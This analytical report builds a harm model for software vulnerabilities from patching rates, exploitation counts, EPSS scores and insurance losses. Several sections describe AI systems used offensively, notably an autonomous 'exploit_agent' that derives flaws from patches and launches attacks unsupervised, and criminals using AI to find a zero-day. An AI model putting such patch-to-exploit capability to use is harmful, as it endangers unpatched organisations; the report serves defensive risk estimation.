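Verizon and Qualys aren't independent sources, because Qualys supplied remediation records for Verizon's report. Qualys sells software for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and its records come from organisations that use it. These organisations have at least decided to look for flaws, so they probably patch faster than small firms with no security staff. Qualys also has a commercial reason to emphasise slow patching, although its survival curve is still valuable.

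Tenable contributed data to Verizon's 2025 report and compared how long different industries took to fix 17 edge-device flaws. Delays varied by industry and often lasted months. If the sample consists of Tenable's customers, it may underrepresent small firms, which are less likely to buy its products. Internet scans cover systems whether or not their owners are customers, so they are a better source on small firms' exposed systems, as long as the scanner can tell whether a system has been patched.

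Some sectors have practical reasons to patch slowly. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) points out that owners of medical devices and industrial control systems often need to coordinate with the supplier before changing anything. When they can't patch, they have to rely on other protections, such as isolating the device.

A single average patching curve can misrepresent who the victims are. Suppose web companies and hospitals each own half the vulnerable hosts. In each group, 10% of hosts are never patched, and the rest are patched with a half-life of 7 days at web companies and 90 days at hospitals. Hospitals would own 60% of the unpatched hosts on day 5 and 85% on day 80. A later attack would have fewer victims, but a larger share would be hospitals, which may lose more from each compromise. Analysts should use separate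 curves for sectors whose losses per compromise differ.

### Exploits made from patches

AI matters to this part of a threat model mainly because it can shorten the time between a patch and an exploit. Mythos Preview's Firefox exploits are relevant because they targeted flaws Mozilla had already fixed. But in that test the model started with crashes that another model had found, so it didn't have to work out the flaws from the patches.

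Attackers are now trying to automate the whole process. In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that criminals and spies were using AI systems that work with little supervision. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) describes one such system, exploit_agent, which researchers found on an exposed server. It was designed to examine software updates, identify the flaws they fixed, and write exploits for computers without the update. It could then attempt the attacks without a person directing each step. The operator seemed particularly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

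The server also held data stolen from victims, which is good evidence that the operator had broken into real systems. But the server contained other hacking tools, so the data may not have come from exploits that the AI wrote. Google didn't disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked. The discovery therefore supports using a shorter delay before attacks in a threat model, but it doesn't show how much shorter the delay should be, or what value to use for a, the share of unpatched systems that attackers compromise. John Hultquist, chief analyst at the Google group, says attackers mostly still go after "known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale".

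### How publishing a fix can raise the risk

Publishing a patch lowers the risk later, but it can raise the risk at first because it gives attackers a hint while nearly every system is still vulnerable.

A simplified example shows how long keeping a flaw secret could do less expected harm than publishing a patch. Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that attackers discover the unpublished flaw and attack all 100,000 vulnerable hosts. If the maintainer publishes a patch, there is instead a 50% chance of one wave of attacks on day 5, when 90,200 hosts are unpatched, so the expected number of hosts attacked is 45,100. Under secrecy, the expected number would take about 30 months to reach that level. If attackers needed 80 days to write the exploit, publication would lead to an expected 12,100 hosts attacked, and secrecy would become the worse choice after about six months.

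AI makes publication riskier by speeding up exploits, but it also makes secrecy riskier because other people's models may find the same flaw. If the monthly chance of discovery were 10% instead of 2%, secrecy would become worse than publication after about six months, even if an exploit appeared on day 5. These probabilities are invented, and nobody has good measurements of how often attackers rediscover flaws that AI has found. But a threat model that counts every upstream patch as an immediate reduction in harm will be wrong in the first weeks.

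Maintainers can reduce the danger by briefly keeping the flaw secret while they share the fix with the companies that use their software, so that every product has an update ready on the day the code becomes public. Withholding the technical details for a few weeks is likely to help less than it used to, because a tool such as exploit_agent starts from the patch.

### Automated patching

Defenders can use AI and other automation to write patches or to install them. Writing patches faster shortens the time when no fix exists, but it doesn't help owners who already have more updates than they can install. Verizon's figures suggest that many owners are in this position. IT Brew's *By the numbers* reports that Alex Pinto, lead author of Verizon's report, argued that patching faster had become impossible at current volumes and that organisations should also reduce what attackers can reach. A passage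 from the Verizon report, quoted by runZero, says that organisations at their best fix only 30% to 40% of known exploited flaws in the first week after detection. If 10% of systems are never patched, that implies a half-life of roughly 8 to 12 days, and about 70% to 77% of systems would still be open on day 5.

Automatic installation could affect this far more than a modest speed-up of manual patching. In the earlier example, halving the half-life to 15 days would leave 81,400 of the 100,000 hosts vulnerable on day 5. If half the hosts instead updated automatically with a half-life of one day, and the rest patched as before, only 46,700 would remain vulnerable.

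deSouza recommends automatic patching for internet-facing systems where possible, and lists Google tools that find and fix flaws with AI, including one called CodeMender. Qualys reaches a similar conclusion and sells products that automate the work. Neither gives results from a comparison of automated and manual patching, so the one-day half-life above is an assumption. There are also good reasons for caution. An update can break a system that people depend on, and attackers sometimes insert malicious code into a library's own updates, in which case the organisations that install them first suffer most.

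### CISA's new deadlines

The US government has responded by asking its agencies to patch a small number of flaws very quickly and to postpone many others. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the June directive that ranks patching by risk, cites AI as one reason, because AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the flaw's exploitation. The previous rule gave agencies 14 days for most flaws in the KEV catalogue and six months for older ones. The new one sets each flaw's deadline using four yes-or-no questions about exposure, known exploitation, automation and the control an attacker gains. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) describes the 16 possible combinations of answers, which fall into five groups.

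| Deadline | Flaws it covers |
|---|---|
| 3 days, with a check for intruders | Known exploited flaws that give total control |
| 3 days | Certain other dangerous combinations, such as an exposed system with an automatable flaw that gives total control |
| 14 days | Most other known exploited flaws and several high-risk combinations |
| 60 days | Lower-risk combinations, such as an automatable flaw that gives partial control of an unexposed system |
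| Next major upgrade | Flaws that meet none of the four criteria |

The three-day deadline for flaws that are not yet in the KEV catalogue is the most relevant to AI-built exploits. A flaw enters the catalogue only after someone has tried to use it, so a deadline that depends on a listing may come too late for the first victims. If the deadline runs from the patch's release, an agency with 14 days could comply and still have every system unpatched on day 5, while an agency that met a three-day deadline should have no unpatched systems by then.

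The check for intruders, which CISA calls forensic triage, matters because a patch stops new break-ins but doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside. According to Inside Privacy, CISA's guidance recommends saving evidence that would disappear when a machine is switched off, applying the patch within a day of the KEV listing, and finishing a report within three days. The harm formula should therefore count a patched system as a victim if attackers broke in before the patch.

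Agencies may also get a longer deadline for fixing a flaw by taking the affected system off the public internet. In the formula, this removes the system from N. It prevents the same direct attack as patching would, and can be much quicker.

When CISA tested the scheme on data from one large agency, only 1% of the flaws fell into the three-day groups and 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalogue, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. The 1% figure from one agency doesn't show whether he is right, because 1% of a very large number of flaws may be a lot of urgent work, and AI-built exploits could move more flaws into the urgent groups.

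The deadlines apply only from 7 December 2026, so there is no compliance record yet. The directive binds federal civilian agencies, and FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for government use, is extending similar rules to cloud providers from the same date. FedRAMP's rules require providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless they have evidence to the contrary. That default seems sensible now that AI can do more of the work of automating exploits. However, most systems in an internet-wide count belong to neither federal civilian agencies nor these cloud providers, so an analyst shouldn't replace measured patch rates with CISA's deadlines.

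## How many vulnerabilities are exploited, and how soon

The first factor in the harm formula is q, the probability that attackers use a flaw at all. A common way to estimate it is to divide the number of flaws attackers have used by the number published. For 2026, this gives 1.4% with the security firm VulnCheck's figures and 0.23% with Google's. The two organisations count different things, and both miss attacks that nobody detected.

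### How researchers detect attacks

Researchers learn of attacks from several sources. They put decoys on the internet and record what attackers send to the decoys. Network sensors compare traffic with signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks. Incident responders investigate break-ins for victims, and software suppliers sometimes announce attacks on their customers.

All of these methods miss some attacks. Decoys attract people who attack the whole internet, but someone who has chosen ten companies as targets has no reason to touch a decoy. Signatures detect only attacks that somebody has already described, and *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) warns that data from signature-based sensors may therefore miss some exploitation. Incident responders can find attackers who are more careful, but only at organisations that noticed a break-in and asked for help.

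The sources also overlap little. In the first half of 2026, Garrity counted 79 organisations that were the first to report an attack on at least one flaw. VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its catalogue in that period, and its decoys, which are real machines with vulnerable software, recorded attacks on 61 of them. CISA's KEV catalogue included only 12 of those 61.

Most exploited flaws affect few organisations. According to Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, half of all known exploited CVEs never appear in more than one in 5,000 organisations, and fewer than 5% affect more than one in ten. An analyst who takes q from a broad catalogue should therefore use a low average value for a, the share of unpatched systems that attackers compromise.

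### How EPSS produces a probability

EPSS uses evidence of past attacks to predict future ones. Its developers record what people knew about each CVE on a past date, such as its age and whether exploit code was public, and check whether anyone detected exploitation in the following 30 days. They train a machine-learning model on these records to find which features tend to come before exploitation, and apply it to current CVEs.

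The first version used 16 features, and the third used 1,477, according to *SecScore* (2024). The third version relies on a method called XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Every tree adds to or subtracts from a flaw's total, s. In the method's standard form, this formula converts the total into a probability:

**p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))**

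A flaw with a total of −4 has a probability of 1.8%. If someone publishes exploit code and that adds 2 to the total, the probability rises to 11.9%. (These totals are invented.)

The model has improved with each version. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the fifth version scored 0.633 and the fourth 0.514 on a May 2026 test of how well a model ranks exploited flaws above the others. A perfect model would score 1, and random guessing about 0.025.

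A good ranking is enough for deciding what to patch first, but a harm estimate needs accurate probabilities. If a model doubled all its scores, the ranking would stay the same and every estimate of q would be twice as high. The scores have to be *calibrated*, meaning that attackers exploit about 2% of the flaws that score 2%. An analyst could then add up the scores to estimate how many flaws attackers will exploit, so 1,000 flaws at 2% each would imply about 20. Outsiders can download the daily scores, but *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* notes that the underlying data and model are not public, which makes calibration hard to check independently.

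Even a calibrated score gives only the probability of *detected* exploitation. If sensors detect only half of the flaws that attackers use, the score will be about half the true probability. Empirical Security's own data cover more than 18,000 exploited CVEs, but the company's *Empirical Foundation* says that a lack of recorded activity "only means we did not see it".

EPSS has two further weaknesses for flaws that AI finds. It only scores flaws that have a CVE, so it can't score most of the candidates on Anthropic's dashboard. It is also trained on past attacks, so it may underestimate the risk if AI now lets people exploit flaws that used to take too much work to exploit. Retraining should eventually correct this, but only after the new attacks have happened.

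### VulnCheck's count

VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its catalogue in the first half of 2026. The table shows how long after each CVE was published the first evidence of exploitation appeared. The 2025 column comes from a second series in VulnCheck's chart that closely matches the percentage the firm gives for that year.

| Time from publication to first evidence | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
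| None (attacks came first or on the same day) | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1–31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32–365 days | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| 1–2 years | 92 (10%) | 56 (11%) |
| 2–4 years | 117 (13%) | 37 (7%) |
| More than 4 years | 111 (13%) | 55 (11%) |
| **Total** | **884** | **495** |

The median time to exploitation fell from 120 days to 80, and Garrity concludes that attackers appear to be exploiting flaws faster. But the share of flaws with evidence of exploitation within 31 days barely changed, at 38% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The main change was in flaws more than two years old, which fell from 26% of the total to 19%. Having fewer old flaws in the total lowers the median even if attackers are no faster at exploiting new ones.

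Growth in the number of published flaws can also make the typical exploited flaw younger, even if attackers have not become any faster. Suppose that attackers normally start using 200 flaws a year, 100 of them within a year of publication and 100 older. If publications double and attackers use the same share of them, the number of newer flaws rises to 200 while the number of older ones stays at 100 for now.

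The 1.4% figure is the number of flaws added to the catalogue (495) divided by the number of CVEs published in the same six months (which works out at roughly 35,000). It isn't the share of those CVEs that attackers used, because 148 of the 495 flaws were more than a year old. Without those 148, the ratio is about 1.0%.

The ratio of known exploited vulnerabilities to published ones peaked at 2.7% in the second half of 2023 and has fallen because publications grew faster than known exploitation. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks both counts, attributes some of the growth in publications to more organisations being able to issue CVE numbers, which adds records without adding flaws. It therefore never divides one count by the other.

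### Why other counts differ

Google Threat Intelligence Group counts far fewer exploited vulnerabilities in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). It recorded 141 from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, gives the monthly averages as 10.5 in 2025 and 18 in 2026. Markovic reports that monthly disclosures more than doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August.

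Zero-days rose from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026, with 22 in August. Subtracting them from the totals leaves about 2.5 n-days a month in 2025 and seven in 2026. N-days account for around 60% of the growth, which fits Google's suspicion that attackers use AI to find flaws by studying patches.

Google's 0.23% seems to be the share of flaws disclosed in 2026 that attackers had already used, since 141 is 0.23% of about 61,000. So Google appears to leave out older flaws, which VulnCheck includes. This explains only part of the gap, because even if flaws more than a year old are excluded, VulnCheck's ratio is still about four times Google's.

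Most of the remaining difference probably comes from coverage. VulnCheck accepts reports from many organisations, including specialists in WordPress plugins. Google's report on zero-days in 2025 draws on Google Threat Intelligence Group's own research and on public reports that the group considers reliable. For example, VulnCheck lists 28 exploited flaws in AI software, such as tools for running models and building agents, for the first half of the year, while Google has confirmed only a handful over a longer period.

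Other organisations use different rules. The security firm Rapid7 counts newly exploited flaws of high or critical severity, and found 43 in the third quarter (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions to CISA's catalogue by 27 November.

| Count | Period in 2026 | Exploited flaws | Per month |
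|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | January–June | 495 | 83 |
| Several catalogues pooled by Zero Day Clock | January–August | 674 | 84 |
| CISA | To 27 November | 324 | 30 |
| Google | January–August | 141 | 18 |
| Rapid7 | July–September | 43 | 14 |

An analyst can use any of these counts as long as the other factors match it. VulnCheck's total includes many flaws with few victims. Google's probably contains a larger share of serious attacks, but it will miss more minor ones. Combining a high q from VulnCheck with a high a from a few famous attacks would exaggerate the harm.

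In more recent data, known exploitation has grown faster than the 10% VulnCheck reported for the first half of the year. *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026) reports that CISA had added 37% more flaws by the end of September than by the same point a year earlier. By late November, the increase was 45%, with 324 additions against 224 in 2025. The number of published flaws grew much faster, by 105% according to Rosendahl, and the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). CISA's additions had already grown by 30% between 2024 and 2025, so part of this year's increase continues an earlier trend.

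### How soon attacks begin

Published figures for the speed of exploitation differ even more than the totals. VulnCheck's median is 80 days, while Rapid7 reports an average of three days and says that 71% of the exploitation it tracked began within a week of disclosure. Rapid7's sample must contain very few flaws that were first exploited long after disclosure, unless attacks before disclosure count as negative numbers. This is because a single flaw first exploited after a year would add more than eight days to the average of 43 flaws.

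ProjectDiscovery's *The vulnerability curve bent with the AI curve* discusses average times to exploitation from Mandiant, Google's incident response business. The average for 2023 was five days without 15 outliers and 47 days with them. For 2024 and 2025 the average was below zero, because so many attacks came before disclosure and were counted as negative times.

Suppose attackers first exploit two flaws 90 and 20 days before disclosure, and three others 3, 10 and 60 days after it. The average time from disclosure to first exploitation is about −7 days, and the median is 3. Adding a sixth flaw, first exploited after 400 days, raises the average to about 60 days but the median only to 6.5. Reports of a "collapse" in the time to exploitation can therefore depend on a few flaws exploited unusually early or late.

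A threat model should use the whole distribution of times to first known attack, because the share of systems still unpatched does not fall at a constant rate. In the earlier patching example, with a half-life of 30 days and 10% of systems never patched, 24% of systems would be unpatched at VulnCheck's median of 80 days. But if attacks follow the 2026 column of the table, with the middle groups at about day 15 and day 120, an average of 42% would be unpatched at the first known attack. Using the median alone would miss nearly half of the vulnerable systems, mainly because it ignores attacks that come before or soon after a patch.

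Even this is probably an underestimate, since the first known attack may come well after the first actual one. When a researcher discovers an old break-in, the catalogue may record the date of the report rather than that of the attack.

### Are flaws found by AI more dangerous?

To compare AI-found flaws with others, Garrity combined his own list of CVEs credited to Anthropic with a list from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws, or 1.3%, which is close to the overall ratio of 1.4%. Garrity concludes that the data do not suggest AI-found flaws are inherently more likely to be exploited.

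With only 14 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8% to 2.2%, so the true rate could be over 50% higher than the overall ratio of 1.4% or about 40% lower. The two figures also aren't directly comparable, because the overall ratio includes attacks on flaws from earlier years. The adjusted figure of 1.0% may be a fairer comparison if most AI-found flaws are recent, but it also lies inside the interval. The rate for Anthropic's programme alone is even less certain. Attackers had used one of its 126 published CVEs, a flaw in the publishing software Ghost, and the interval runs from almost zero to about 4%.

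The main problem is that defenders found most of these flaws and reported them to maintainers, who could release a patch before attackers knew what to look for. A larger sample would not solve this. An attacker who finds a flaw with AI has no reason to report it and probably searched for it in order to use it, so q may be close to 1 for such flaws.

If attackers exploit 1.3% of published flaws, they would use 13 of every 1,000 that defenders publish. Attackers who found 13 flaws themselves and used them all would exploit just as many, and every vulnerable system would still be unpatched when the attacks began.

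**Recent flaws.** Many AI-found flaws have been public for only a few months, so evidence of exploitation may still emerge. In VulnCheck's data for 2026, the first evidence of exploitation appeared more than 31 days after publication for 61% of exploited flaws, and more than a year after for 30%. If the exploited flaws known so far are only half of the eventual total, 28 of the 1,061 flaws (2.6%) will be exploited.

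Spies and careful criminals may use a flaw against a few targets without setting off a sensor. This can happen with any flaw, but it matters more if AI lets attackers find a new flaw for each target, because researchers may never see the same attack twice.

Markovic notes that CVE records have no standard way to show that AI found a flaw. Some AI-found flaws are therefore in the comparison group, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

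The choice of software matters too. Google found that half of the flaws it classed as probably AI-discovered let an attacker run code on a machine remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. It rated 58% of these AI-discovered flaws as medium risk, compared with 28% of the others. Only about 3% of each group rated above medium, so AI has not raised the share of flaws in the most dangerous category. Google thinks the differences between the groups largely reflect researchers' decisions to direct their AI systems at important infrastructure.

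Garrity acknowledges several of these limits. He says it's too early to know whether exploitation will catch up with publications, and that 14 cases are too few to show which products are most at risk. He expects to learn more as strong models become widely available. Overall, he judges that the impact so far has been "real but modest" and that people have exaggerated it relative to the evidence.

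There is a good case that this judgement holds for the first half of 2026. About 200 flaws reached VulnCheck's catalogue within 31 days of publication, roughly the same as in earlier periods, even though far more flaws were available. Similarly, *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) reports that attackers had used only three of the 975 flaws in Microsoft's September release. Cisco Talos counted one of 1,415 for October, but made that count on the day of the release (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Rapid7's Christiaan Beek also argues that exploitation has not surged along with discovery, and notes that only 8% of the threat reports his team tracked mention AI as part of an attack.

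A plausible explanation from Cisco Talos is that attackers need only enough working flaws to reach their targets and can use the same ones against many organisations. If so, another thousand flaws found by defenders may add little harm. But the slow growth of KEV catalogues would also be weaker evidence of safety, because a catalogue counts each flaw only once. If AI helped attackers hit ten times as many organisations with the flaws they already use, the count would not change.

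The sample also comes mostly from a period when defenders had better models than attackers. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, so evaluators can infer little from the 1,061 flaws about what criminals with the same model would have done. To estimate that, they would need to know how many flaws attackers could find and use before anyone else found them, and how many more organisations attackers would target. They can't work out either number from a low exploitation rate among flaws that defenders have already disclosed.

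### An AI-found flaw under attack

An AI agent from the company Hacktron found CVE-2026-1731 in BeyondTrust software that companies use to give staff and suppliers remote access to their systems. Google saw one group of attackers exploit the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more within seven days. The attackers stole data and installed malware, including programs that mine cryptocurrency.

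Anyone on the internet could use this flaw without a password, so attackers might have exploited it just as quickly if a person had found it. Mascellino reports that Google treats confirmed attacks on AI-found flaws as an early indicator rather than an established trend.

### The criminal zero-day of May 2026

In May, Google reported the first case it had identified of attackers using AI both to find a zero-day and to build an exploit for it. The flaw let them bypass two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for managing systems through a browser. The criminals planned to use it in a mass attack. The Decoder's *Google says it stopped a mass cyberattack* reports that Google stopped the plan, but a Fortune summary of the findings by Google Threat Intelligence Group says only that Google's discovery of the flaw "may have" prevented the attack. Google does not believe the criminals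 used its Gemini model.

The case shows that the gap in VulnCheck's sample exists in practice, because criminals had found a flaw with AI and kept it secret to use in an attack. But one case isn't enough to estimate a rate, and it doesn't show that the criminals needed AI to find the flaw.

The case also shows that successful defence can remove evidence. If no attack took place, the flaw doesn't meet the usual requirement for a KEV catalogue, so an analyst who counted only exploited flaws would miss it. Yet the attack might have reached many systems if Google had found the flaw a few weeks later. Threat models should therefore include prevented attacks as evidence of what attackers can do, but not count them towards past victims.

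### Where attacks concentrate

Attackers exploit flaws in some kinds of software more than others. A third of the flaws VulnCheck added to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 were in content management systems, which run websites. Many were in WordPress plugins, which are add-ons written by other developers. Australia's cyber agency warned of a large campaign against content management systems.

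Better reporting explains part of this concentration. Garrity links the growth in exploited flaws since 2024 to Patchstack, Wordfence and WPScan, which began assigning many more CVE numbers to flaws in WordPress plugins. Patchstack and Wordfence were the first to report exploitation of 90 of the 495 flaws. Some plugins run on very few websites, so a third of the exploited flaws may not account for a third of the harm.

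Edge devices are the other main target. Google puts edge and security devices at 14% of the flaws exploited in 2026 and rates over 65% of those flaws as high or critical risk. According to Rosendahl, network equipment, a broader category, accounts for 27% of CISA's catalogue. These devices accept connections from the internet and often give access to the systems behind them. Rapid7's results fit this pattern, since 34 of its 43 newly exploited flaws required no login or user action.

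An analyst can use such figures to adjust q for a type of product:

**q for the product type = overall q × (its share of exploited flaws ÷ its share of published flaws)**

If edge devices account for 14% of exploited flaws but only 2% of published ones, their q is seven times the average. Google's overall rate is 0.23%, so the rate for edge devices would be 1.6%. The 2% is an assumption, and the calculation needs a real count of published flaws for each product type, because a product could have a large share of exploited flaws just because it has many known flaws.

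Detection methods make exploitation look somewhat more concentrated than it is. A decoy on the internet can record an attack on a firewall or a website, but not a malicious web page attacking somebody's browser or an intruder using a Linux kernel flaw inside a company's network. Many of the flaws AI has found are of these less visible kinds. Attackers may well use such flaws less often than flaws in firewalls, but researchers are also less likely to notice when they do.

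## From compromised systems to losses

The last factor in the harm formula, L, is the average loss per compromised system. Insurers hold much of the best data on losses because they pay for part of them. But they count claims by organisation rather than by machine, so an analyst can't estimate total losses by multiplying the number of compromised systems by the average claim.

The loss per machine can be much smaller than the loss per insurance claim. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) uses a damage estimate of $1.7 billion, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives more than $5 billion. These estimates imply a loss of roughly $200 to $600 per machine, whereas the average cyber insurance claim is over $100,000. The CrowdStrike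 failure was an accident, and an attacker who steals data would probably cause larger losses per machine. Even so, a thousand compromised machines may belong to only a few organisations and so lead to only a few claims.

### What a compromise costs

A victim usually pays specialists to remove the intruder and rebuild its systems. It may also have money stolen, pay a ransom, or lose income while it can't operate, which insurers call business interruption. Customers whose data leaked may sue months later. An attack can also harm other companies. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) describes one that stopped production at a carmaker and did damage throughout the British economy.

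At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) covers claims from the insurer's clients, which are mostly small and medium-sized US companies. The average claim in 2025 was $221,000, and the average ransomware claim was $508,000. Claims averaged $433,000 when the attacker got in through a remote-access tool and $109,000 when the attack began with an email. An estimate for a flaw in a remote-access gateway should therefore use an L above the overall average.

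Ransomware attackers demanded $980,000 on average, but only 32% of the victims who received a demand paid, and those who did paid an average of $371,000. Payments therefore averaged about $119,000 per demand, less than a quarter of the average ransomware claim.

One in three ransomware claims included a payment for business interruption. At-Bay puts the average at $510,000 for these claims and $168,000 for the rest. But those figures would give an overall average of about $282,000, not the reported $508,000, so they can't all describe the same set of claims. Interruption clearly adds to the cost, but the threefold difference is uncertain.

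The average claim also varies between insurers. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026) gives figures for Coalition, which has over 100,000 policyholders. Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) covers much larger companies.

| Insurer | Typical clients | Period | Average loss per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition | Businesses in five countries | 2025 | $116,000 |
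| At-Bay | US companies, mostly with revenue under $500 million | 2025 | $221,000 |
| Resilience | Companies with average revenue of $2.04 billion | First half of 2026 | $470,000 |

The Resilience figure covers only the 3.4% of claims that have led to a loss. The average loss across all of Resilience's claims is about $16,000. Both the 3.4% and the $16,000 will probably rise, because recent claims often take months to settle.

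Insurers also pay out less than victims lose. The policy limit capped At-Bay's largest interruption claim at $5 million, and the true cost was probably much higher. The Geneva Association, an insurance research body, reports that payouts covered close to 70% of incident costs in one group of cases. At that rate, a payout of $221,000 would mean a loss of about $316,000.

Even a complete estimate of financial losses would omit some of the worst harm. The CrowdStrike failure led hospitals to cancel surgeries. An insurer may compensate a hospital for the lost income, but that payment does not measure how the delay affected patients. A threat model for hospitals or utilities should therefore estimate delayed treatment, injuries and deaths separately from financial losses.

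### Why an average can mislead

A few incidents can account for most of the loss. Suppose a flaw has 1,000 victims, of whom 990 lose $20,000 each, nine lose $1 million each, and one loses $100 million. The total is $128.8 million, so the average loss is $128,800, although 99% of victims lose less than a sixth of that.

An analyst who surveyed 100 of these victims at random would have a 90% chance of missing the largest loss. The sample average would then typically be about $29,000, less than a quarter of the true average. If the sample included the largest loss, its average would exceed $1 million, far above the true average.

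Losses from real claims are similarly uneven. In the first half of 2026, extortion accounted for 5.8% of Resilience's claims but 73% of its losses, so the average extortion claim cost about 44 times as much as the average other claim. An analyst should estimate the chance that a compromise leads to extortion separately from the cost of the extortion.

### Do visible weaknesses predict breaches?

The harm formula assumes that organisations with more exposed weaknesses suffer more attacks. Researchers have tested this by comparing what outsiders can see of an organisation's systems with its record of breaches. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, Liu, Sarabi and colleagues used 258 externally measurable features of organisations' networks to forecast incidents.

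This method works poorly for small firms. Many rent computers from cloud companies, which often reassign addresses, so nobody can reliably match a scan result to the firm responsible. Sarabi, Karir and Liu (2025), in *Scoring the Unscorables*, instead recorded which technologies each organisation's website used, such as its publishing software and visitor trackers. They then trained a model to distinguish 1,748 domains of organisations with reported incidents from 3,971 others.

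The model gave a randomly chosen victim a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-victim 89% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The figure was 92% for a database of general incidents and 87% for ransomware. It fell to between 79% and 85% when Sarabi and colleagues trained the model on one type of incident and tested it on the other.

This is good evidence that outsiders can see signs of risk, but it doesn't mean most organisations the model flags will have a breach. In its best case, the model identified 78% of victims and wrongly flagged 10% of non-victims. If 1.54% of organisations had an incident each year, matching Coalition's claim rate, only about one in nine flagged organisations would be a victim.

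The comparison may also exaggerate the model's accuracy. The victims came from incident reports, while the other organisations came from a list of popular websites, so the model may partly have learned to recognise the kinds of organisation whose breaches become public. The crawler visited the victims' websites after their incidents, when the victims might already have changed their technology. One of the researchers works for a risk-analytics company.

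Surveys give weaker results. *Digital Adoption and Cyber Security* (2025) analyses a survey of Canadian businesses, 18% of which reported an incident in 2021. After adjusting for other differences, the study found no association between incidents and the use of a VPN, a tool that gives staff remote access to a private network. Firms with one or two security employees were about seven percentage points more likely to report an incident than firms with none, but this result was only borderline significant. It may arise because security staff notice more attacks. The literature review in *STRisk* (2024) also describes a higher risk of breaches at companies that invested more in security, which may be because companies with more to lose spend more on protection.

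### What insurance claims show about exposed products

Insurers know which products their clients use and which clients later make claims. At-Bay's *VPNs from Cisco and Citrix Riskiest Products for Ransomware* (2025) reports that companies running VPN equipment on their own premises were nearly four times as likely to suffer ransomware as companies with a cloud VPN or none. Companies using Cisco and Citrix SSL VPNs were nearly seven times as likely to suffer it as companies without a detected VPN. The data covered more than 100,000 policy years (a policy year is one company insured for one year).

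At-Bay's announcement does not mention any adjustment for company size. In 2024, its clients with revenue between $100 million and $500 million made ransomware claims 5.5 times as often as those with revenue under $25 million. If half of VPN users were in the larger group, compared with 5% of other companies, size alone would make ransomware claims about 2.7 times as common among VPN users. Even if every user were large and every non-user small, the ratio would be 5.5. Size could therefore explain much of the fourfold difference, but probably not all of the sevenfold one.

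The products' software flaws may not explain the rest. Team Cymru's *Coalition's Daniel Woods on What Cyber Insurance Claims Reveal About Security Controls* reports that half of ransomware incidents among Coalition's clients began with a VPN or firewall, but attackers used stolen passwords in 40% to 60% of those cases. Flaws in these devices would then account for only 20% to 30% of ransomware incidents. The same source reports that users of Cisco ASA firewalls filed claims at five times the rate of their peers, but patching every flaw might remove only part of that difference.

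These insurers also sell security services, so they have a commercial reason to emphasise the dangers those services address. At-Bay reports that none of its monitoring customers made a claim for an attack by Akira, the most active ransomware group in its data, though companies that buy monitoring may also be more careful in other ways. But insurers lose money when they misjudge risk, so they also have a reason to measure it well.

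Claims also help check forecasts about AI. In the first half of 2026, Resilience recorded no claims involving a flaw found by a frontier model. It attributed 85.3% of losses to social engineering, where the attacker deceives a person, and only 7.0% to known vulnerabilities. However, Resilience assigns each claim to a single point of failure. If an attacker tricks an employee and then uses a software flaw to take over the network, the loss may count only as social engineering. Investigators also may not know whether a model found the flaw.

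### One flaw, many victims

Many organisations use the same products and suppliers, so they can suffer losses at the same time. An estimate that treats each victim as independent will miss this.

If 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a $100,000 loss in a year, the expected number of victims is 100 and the expected loss is $10 million. If the incidents are independent, more than 150 victims in a year would be extremely unlikely. But suppose ordinary attacks cause only 60 of the expected victims, and each year there is a 1% chance that a flaw in a shared product hits 4,000 companies at once. The expected loss is still $10 million, but about once a century the total would exceed $400 million.

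A government or insurer that relies on the harm formula can therefore have the right expected loss and still be unprepared for the worst year. The expected loss may also be wrong, because an analyst with data from only a few ordinary years would see about 60 victims a year and underestimate the average by 40%.

Resilience's claims show how much one event can matter. Incidents at suppliers caused 81.5% of its losses in the first half of 2024 and 2.3% in the first half of 2026. Resilience attributes the fall to the absence of a widespread event, not to lower exposure. One of the 2024 events was a ransomware attack on CDK Global, which supplied software to about 15,000 car dealerships. Henderson and colleagues cite an estimate of $1.02 billion for the dealerships' losses. That is a modest loss of about $68,000 per dealership, but the total was large because so many of them used the same supplier.

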